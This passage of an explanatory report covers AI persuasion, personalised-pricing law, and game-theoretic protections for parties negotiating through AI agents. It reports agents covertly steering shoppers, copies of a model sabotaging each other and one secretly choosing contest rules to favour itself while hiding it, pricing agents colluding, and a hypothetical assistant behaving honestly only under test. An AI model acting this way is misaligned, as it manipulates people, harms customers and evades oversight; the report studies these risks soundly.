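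This may not carry over to other kinds of negotiation. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports mixed results from studies comparing talks between people, between AI agents, and between people and AI agents.

### Does knowing the person help an AI persuade them?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which participants chose a product using either a search page or a chat agent. The researchers randomly marked one product in five as sponsored.

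| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored product |
|---|---|
| Search page | about 22% |
| Chat agent that listed sponsored products first | 26.8% |
| Chat agent told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with explicit sponsorship labels | 55.5% |
| The same, told to conceal its persuasion | 40.7% |

Changing from search to chat made no clear difference, but telling the agent to persuade nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices. The agent did not get people to buy more overall. When participants could keep the product or take cash instead, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no reliable difference between the versions. A seller could profit from such persuasion by charging brands for their extra sales, even if shoppers spent no more overall.

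These figures show that a conversation can change what people choose, but not whether personal information adds to the effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. Some debaters had details about their counterpart, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human debater of moving someone towards its side. Without them, it was not reliably more persuasive than people.

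Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Personalising the arguments added only a small amount of persuasion, less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade and changing its instructions both had much larger effects, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

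The results may differ because the studies made different comparisons, as well as because they differed in size. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human debaters, so their headline figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had without personal details. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personalisation, which isolates its effect.

Experiments from 2026 have not settled the question. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued against an expert's recommendation to 407 people with no prior knowledge of the subject. Personalising the arguments did not make them more persuasive by raising trust, and people tended to defer to the assistant over the expert even without personalisation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which separates matching a person's style from using facts about them, describes the earlier evidence as mixed. It cites a study in which conversations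 tailored to each person reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for two months. But that study compared them with chats on unrelated subjects, so it does not show how much the tailoring added.

The type of personal information a system has may explain some of this. Age and politics are weak clues to what will convince someone. In Dezfouli and colleagues' first task, the program had no such details, but it had data on each person's latest choice and whether that choice was rewarded.

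### Prices set for one person

A company that sets prices needs to know what each customer will pay, and personal data can be more useful for this than for winning an argument. As the earlier example with three kinds of buyer showed, a seller who predicts exactly how much each buyer values a product can sell to everyone and leave them no gain. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about a customer to set that customer's price, whereas dynamic pricing changes the price with supply and demand.

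In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to hand over information about pricing tools. Its staff reported in January 2025, in their first findings, that suppliers of these tools had worked with at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. The tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts. To protect confidential information, the staff used hypothetical examples, such as a shop that identifies new parents and shows them more expensive baby thermometers first. The findings describe what the tools can do, but not how often prices differ between customers or by how much.

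Later reports give specific examples, though some are weaker than they sound. Wilkins's *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* quotes the city council's list of examples, including an investigation in which different people saw prices up to 23% apart on a grocery delivery platform. The platform, Instacart, said its price tests were random and did not use personal data.

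The council also says that a ride-hailing company raises prices when a customer's phone battery is low. Keith Chen, an economist who worked at Uber, said in 2016 that riders with a low battery were more willing to pay surge prices, but that Uber did not use this to set fares. If that is right, Uber had a useful model of its riders and chose not to use it to set prices.

The best evidence on how much personalised pricing raises profit comes from the job site ZipRecruiter, whose customers are employers. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) randomly varied the prices that new customers saw, then used the results to predict what each employer would pay. Charging everyone a better single price would have raised profit by about 55%, and personal prices would have raised it by a further 19%. Personalisation would have left customers as a group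 worse off, although more than 60% would have gained from lower prices.

Sponsors of a New York pricing bill, writing in *Governor Hochul* in the Bronx Times, credit ZipRecruiter's use of customer data with an 84% rise in profit. According to Dubé and Misra's figures, most of that rise came from setting a better single price for all customers, which needed no data about individual customers.

### What the law requires

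New York was the first state to require companies to tell shoppers about personalised prices. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Data Protection Report (2025). A business that uses a shopper's personal data to set a price must put this notice beside it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Shoppers cannot tell from the notice whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price.

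In October 2025, federal judge Jed Rakoff rejected retailers' constitutional challenge to the law (Volokh, 2025, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*). New York's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation without proving that anyone was harmed (Fenwick, *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*). The law exempts insurers, many financial firms, ride-hailing fares that use location only to calculate distance and time, and some discounts for existing subscribers (Proskauer, 2026).

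In 2026 several legislatures went beyond requiring disclosure. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, Mondaq's *The Price Isn’t Right* and MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describe the new state laws. *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* (Novak, 2026) covers a bill that failed.

| Place | Rule on personalised prices | Progress |
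|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Ban for food retailers and delivery services | Enacted in April 2026 |
| New Jersey | Ban for groceries, covering data from websites, cameras and sensors | Enacted in July 2026 |
| Connecticut | Ban for retailers and delivery services; notice from most other online sellers if data raised the price | Takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York State | Ban for businesses generally, with exemptions | Passed in June 2026; governor undecided in mid-November |
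| New York City | Ban for businesses generally | Council passed it 44–5 on 12 November 2026 |
| California | Restrictions on the practice | Passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote |

New York State's bill, the One Fair Price Act, would raise the maximum penalty to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, or the company's profits from the violation, whichever is greater. Mondaq's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup* reports that the bill exempts loyalty schemes, promotions, discounts for older people and military personnel, and discounts that depend only on past purchases.

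The main dispute is about discounts. The state's Business Council argues that the bill would stop companies from offering some customers lower prices, and has started a six-figure campaign against it. The attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, rejects that reading (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*).

A rule that allows discounts but bans personalised increases is hard to write. Suppose buyers value a product at 1, 2 or 3. A seller who can predict each buyer's value could set a list price of 3, then send a discount of 2 to buyers who value it at 1 and a discount of 1 to those who value it at 2. Every buyer would pay what the product was worth to them, even though the seller never raised a price. Connecticut's notice applies only when data raised the price, so whether it covers this scheme depends on which price regulators treat as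 the starting point.

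## Which rules and commitments protect the party being modelled?

Pricing laws limit what a company may do with its forecast of a customer. Customers who bargain through their own agent can also protect themselves by letting the other side read the agent's code, binding the agent to refuse bad offers, or keeping exact figures from both agents.

### Programs that read each other

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two self-interested players who cannot see each other's plans will both defect. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player instead submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose both submit CliqueBot, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. The two programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else,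 CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. A pair of programs with this property is a program equilibrium.

This protects both players from betrayal but not from unequal terms. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself, which is 1 point here. One program could always cooperate while the other cooperates with probability 7/11, with each set to defect if the other's code changes. In a single round, the players would then average 1.91 and 3.73, the same scores that a full cooperator and Press and Dyson's extortioner get in repeated play. Two programs could also fix the price of the machine at 99 as easily as at 80.

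CliqueBot is also fragile, since it defects if the other program's code contains a single extra space. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". One alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots will both find such a proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

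*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, after about 20 runs on average, and every earlier run copies that move. Against this program, one that always defects would earn 5 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.2. Its owner would do better to cooperate and earn 3.

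According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the best programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their counterparts' code because analysing it was so unreliable. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to run each other's code instead.

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with comments and program names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models were worse at judging programs that make random choices.

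In a second experiment, agents running on Moonshot's Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and each could read its counterpart's previous program before writing its next one. Some had instructions to deceive where that helped. Only they wrote feints into their code, but they did not do much better than the agents they played. Every agent ran on the same model, so the experiment does not show what happens when a strong model reads a weak one's code.

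### Simulating the other player

Running a copy of someone's agent is the most direct way to predict what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where one player can do this at a cost. In its example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering having an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. Bobble could instead have it fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Bobble shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and see what the assistant will do.

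The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are Alice's and then Bobble's.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the third row, which lets Alice simulate Bobble, Bobble would defect if she trusted it, so she walks out and nobody gains. Suppose instead that she can simulate, and that Bobble defects with probability d. In thousands of dollars, Alice earns 25 − 125d on average by trusting blindly and 18 − 25d by simulating, which are equal when d is 7%. If Alice trusts blindly with probability t, and simulates otherwise, Bobble earns 150t on average by defecting and 25 by cooperating, which are equal when t is 1/6. In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and Bobble defects 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and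 Bobble gains $25,000.

If the price of simulation fell to $3,500, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that rate depends on how tempting it is for Bobble to cheat, not on the price. Bobble would cheat half as often, and Alice's average gain would rise to about $20,600.

Bobble benefits from being predictable because the only obstacle to a deal was Alice's lack of trust. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, cheap enough simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before. The old outcome is still possible, though. If Alice expects Bobble to cheat at least 72% of the time, checking is not worth the cost and she refuses the deal.

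Simulation hurts both players when the deal depends on a secret. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second would keep his profit in an account protected by a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. The first would not risk jail on a blind guess. But if she could cheaply simulate him choosing the password, she would steal the money, so he would refuse to start the business and neither would earn the 100.

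A buyer whose agent can be simulated can protect himself by binding it to a lower limit. If his agent accepts any price up to 100, a seller who can run a copy of it will try different prices and then ask for 100. If he has bound the agent to refuse anything above 65, the same tests will lead her to ask for 65. When simulation costs nothing, the simulated player can act as the leader in a Stackelberg game, committing to a strategy to which the simulator then responds. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which this lowers the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the other player's from 1 to 2.

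All of this assumes that the copy behaves exactly like the original. Bobble could hand over fake code or change it afterwards. The assistant might also recognise that it is in a test, behave honestly there and steal once it has the real account.

### Refusing lopsided offers

An agent that refuses every price above 80 protects its owner from a seller who predicts it correctly, but it also loses any deal where the seller sincerely thinks 85 is fair. A softer rule is to accept higher prices only some of the time, so that the seller never gains on average by asking for more. At a price p above 80, the buyer's agent could accept with a probability just under 20/(p − 60). It would accept 85 about 80% of the time and 99 about 51% of the time. In each case the seller's average gain is just under the 20 she would get for certain by asking for 80.

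To do this, the agent needs to know the seller's cost, so the buyer needs his own model of the seller. If he thinks her cost is 50 when it is 60, he will treat 75 as the even price and refuse a fair offer of 80 about one time in six.

A worse danger is that both sides commit to incompatible prices. Suppose the seller can commit to 90 before talks start and the buyer can commit to 70. If only one commits, that side gains 30 and the other gains 10. If neither commits, they settle at 80 and gain 20 each. If both commit, there is no sale. When the other side commits with probability q, committing earns 30(1 − q) on average and staying flexible earns 20 − 10q. These are equal at q = 1/2. If each side independently commits half the time, a quarter of the sales fail and each side averages 15 instead of 20.

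Because the first visible commitment wins, each side wants to commit before it has thought much about the other. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, called this the commitment races problem in 2019. An agent that studies its counterpart first may find that the counterpart has already committed and that its best response is to give in. Careful modelling therefore becomes a disadvantage, and agents have a reason to commit early, when they are most likely to misjudge what the other side will do.

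One protection is to make each side's commitment conditional on the other's. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that ordinary contracts already work this way, since each party promises to perform only if the other does.

### Making conflict cheaper

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different remedy in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They accept that agents will sometimes clash, and suggest that the people the agents represent agree beforehand on a less destructive way for the clash to end.

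Suppose two companies send agents to negotiate over the machine, and each agent can either hold firm or give way. If both hold firm, both carry out threats to cancel other business between the companies, and each company loses 30.

| | Buyer's agent holds firm | Buyer's agent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent holds firm | −30, −30 | 30, 10 |
| Seller's agent gives way | 10, 30 | 20, 20 |

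This game has several equilibria. In one, each agent holds firm 20% of the time and each company averages 18. In two others, one agent always holds firm and the other always gives way. The companies cannot tell which equilibrium they will get.

The two companies now agree that if both agents hold firm, neither company will cancel anything and the machine will go unsold, so each side gets 0 instead of −30. They also instruct their agents to keep bargaining as if such a clash still cost each side 30. The agents then behave as before, and no outcome is worse for either company. In the equilibrium where the agents clash 4% of the time, each company's average payoff rises from 18 to 19.2.

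The change is "safe" because it doesn't depend on a forecast of how the agents will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows more generally that it is sometimes possible to know that one game will turn out better than another without knowing how people will play either. This reasoning needs some assumptions about behaviour. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) spells out a central one, that agents will play two games with the same structure in the same way.

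The instruction to the agents is essential, because if they knew that a clash cost nothing, they would be in the commitment race described above, hold firm half the time and average 15. A company also gains by cheating. If the seller secretly told her agent to hold firm every time while the buyer's agent still did so only 20% of the time, the seller would average 24 and the buyer 8. Each side therefore has to be able to check the other's instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies commitments that the parties can verify afterwards, which is easier to arrange than inspection beforehand.

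In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players' programs first work out what their default strategies would do. If the result is wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both players, which the paper calls renegotiation. A player who knows that renegotiation will rescue a failed deal has less to lose by opening with a tough demand, so the choice of replacement matters a great deal. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) examines how widely the method can be used.

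These protections only spare the buyer the extra harm of a failed threat. They don't make the division fairer. If the seller's agent always holds firm and the buyer's agent always gives way, the seller still gets 30 and the buyer 10.

### Giving the figures to a mediator

In Erdogan and colleagues' tests, several of the strongest models became more extractive when they had the other side's exact values. Agents could instead be given only a ranking of what the other side wants, but with ten goods a ranking was too crude to find the best trades. A mediator could avoid this trade-off by collecting exact figures from both sides and announcing only a recommended deal.

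For the machine, the mediator would hear 60 from the seller and 100 from the buyer, and recommend 80. The seller could not ask for 99. But both sides could still misreport their figures, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies to mediators too, so some good deals would still fail. The result does not apply to a mediator that can verify the figures, for instance by inspecting the agents' instructions. Even then, a buyer who knows the rule can work out from a price of 80 that the seller's cost was 60, and use that the next time they meet.

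The two agents can also manage disclosure without a third party. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, each player's program reveals private information only if the other's program meets certain conditions, such as making a similar disclosure. Earlier proposals did this by checking the exact identity of the other program, an approach with the same weakness as CliqueBot. The paper instead extends Oesterheld's programs, which run each other, to players with private information.

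Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that mediators should step in earlier, while companies are still designing their agents. In their example, two companies preparing to bargain over a contract can each use an expensive model or a cheap one, and one company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards the company that has it.

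| Design of the agents | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both expensive, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Without intervention, the companies end up in the first row, although both would prefer the second. If a platform bans the tool, they end up in the third row. The total rises by 0.67, but the second company loses 0.05 and so has a reason to oppose the ban. If the first company paid the second 0.10, both would be better off than without the ban.

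Their mediator can also help without knowing anyone's secrets. Suppose one company wants the agents to talk in ordinary language and the other wants a structured format. Each scores 5 if both use its choice and 3 if both use the other's, and both lose 2 if they fail to agree. If each chooses at random with the equilibrium probabilities, they average less than 1 each. If a mediator tosses a coin and tells both which option to use, they average 4 each, and neither gains by disobeying. The same coin would settle a commitment race. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose all these payoffs to illustrate their argument and did not test a mediator on working agents.

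Whoever designs the procedure can also bias it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents often sabotaged each other's work. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, they agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest between the three versions. One agent, working in Rust, looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The contest ended the destructive conflict, but the agent that modelled the others best had also chosen the rules. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

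### Norms for agents that negotiate

AI companies have started to ask which of the professional rules for human negotiators should apply to agents. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms on this. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarised the report, the company wants to understand how lawyers represent clients while respecting fair outcomes. It is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users' interests conflict with someone else's, and considering how often an agent should check with its user and how wary it should be of other agents. One idea is to give agents digitally signed documents that confirm the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow.

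Lawyers' rules give the other side only limited protection against deception. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to lie to others about a material fact. Under the official comments, though, statements about how much a client values something, or what settlement the client would accept, usually don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer can therefore usually bluff about a client's limit. Applied to AI agents, the model rules would give a counterpart little protection against an agent that falsely says its user will never pay more than 70. They would be stricter on an agent that invents a fact, such as a rival offer.

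Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish article on the same story, describes the criteria Anthropic's researchers proposed after their September book market. They compared agents with stockbrokers, who in the United States must look for the best available price, and with professions that require a licensing exam. Agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their client. That test would address the main weakness of the book market, where agents often misjudged what their own users wanted, but it would not protect the person on the other side.

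The book market also gives a rough idea of how much people would lose if a norm required their agents to be considerate. Half of the 201 participants had agents told to be ruthless, and the other half had agents told also to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, so people would lose little. Switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to Opus improved results by six times as much. A norm about conduct would therefore leave most of the difference between strong and weak agents in place.

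Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner doubt that agents should be generous by default. They think an agent negotiating a contract should not "split the difference" if its user could get a better deal, and that cooperation should come from incentives that reward both sides. This fairly describes what a user wants from an agent, but it does little to protect a counterpart who cannot retaliate or never notices the loss, like the people with Haiku agents in Anthropic's office market.

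### Agreements at someone else's expense

A deal can benefit everyone who makes it and still harm someone outside it. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments included a Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Each seller paid a wholesale price of 10. Any seller can win every customer by charging slightly less than the others, so competition should push the price down to about 10.

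The researchers used between three and eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

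Other experiments have found the same tendency. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid price wars, and that harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions could affect how high the prices went. In a Harvard Business School study, agents ran a simulated vending machine business for a year with instructions to maximise profit. The researchers neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), the agents' misconduct included failing to pay a refund and colluding on prices.

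Some learning algorithms avoid this. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes work by Jason Hartline and two students, which implies that prices will end up competitive if all sellers use algorithms with no swap regret. The result does not hold if one seller uses a different kind of algorithm.

Suppose two sellers each have a unit cost of 10, customers will pay up to 20, and prices are whole numbers. One seller ignores her rival and charges 20 half the time and 15 the other half. Her rival uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, which learns its best response. A price of 19 sells half the time and earns 4.5 on average, while a price of 14 always sells but earns 4, so the algorithm settles on 19. The first seller makes all the sales when she charges 15 and averages 2.5. Customers pay 17 on average instead of about 10, although neither seller has made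 a threat or a promise and the algorithm has followed the rule that protects it from manipulation.

Several of the safeguards above make collusion easier. Two sellers could each submit a program that charges 20 if the other's code is identical and 10 otherwise. Neither could then gain by undercutting, just as neither CliqueBot gains by defecting. A promise to match any competitor's price, which appears to protect customers, works similarly because a seller who cuts her price wins no business if her rivals match it immediately. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites research showing that such clauses can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice. A mediator that recommends prices to competing sellers would have the same effect if it served only them.

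American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it generally lets a company watch its rivals' public prices and independently choose to match them. A regulator could look at customers' prices as well as the sellers' messages, but this rule makes some kinds of collusion harder to act against. The agents' messages about minimum prices would be strong evidence of an agreement. The agents that used only the listings board left no such messages, yet their customers still faced identical prices from every seller.
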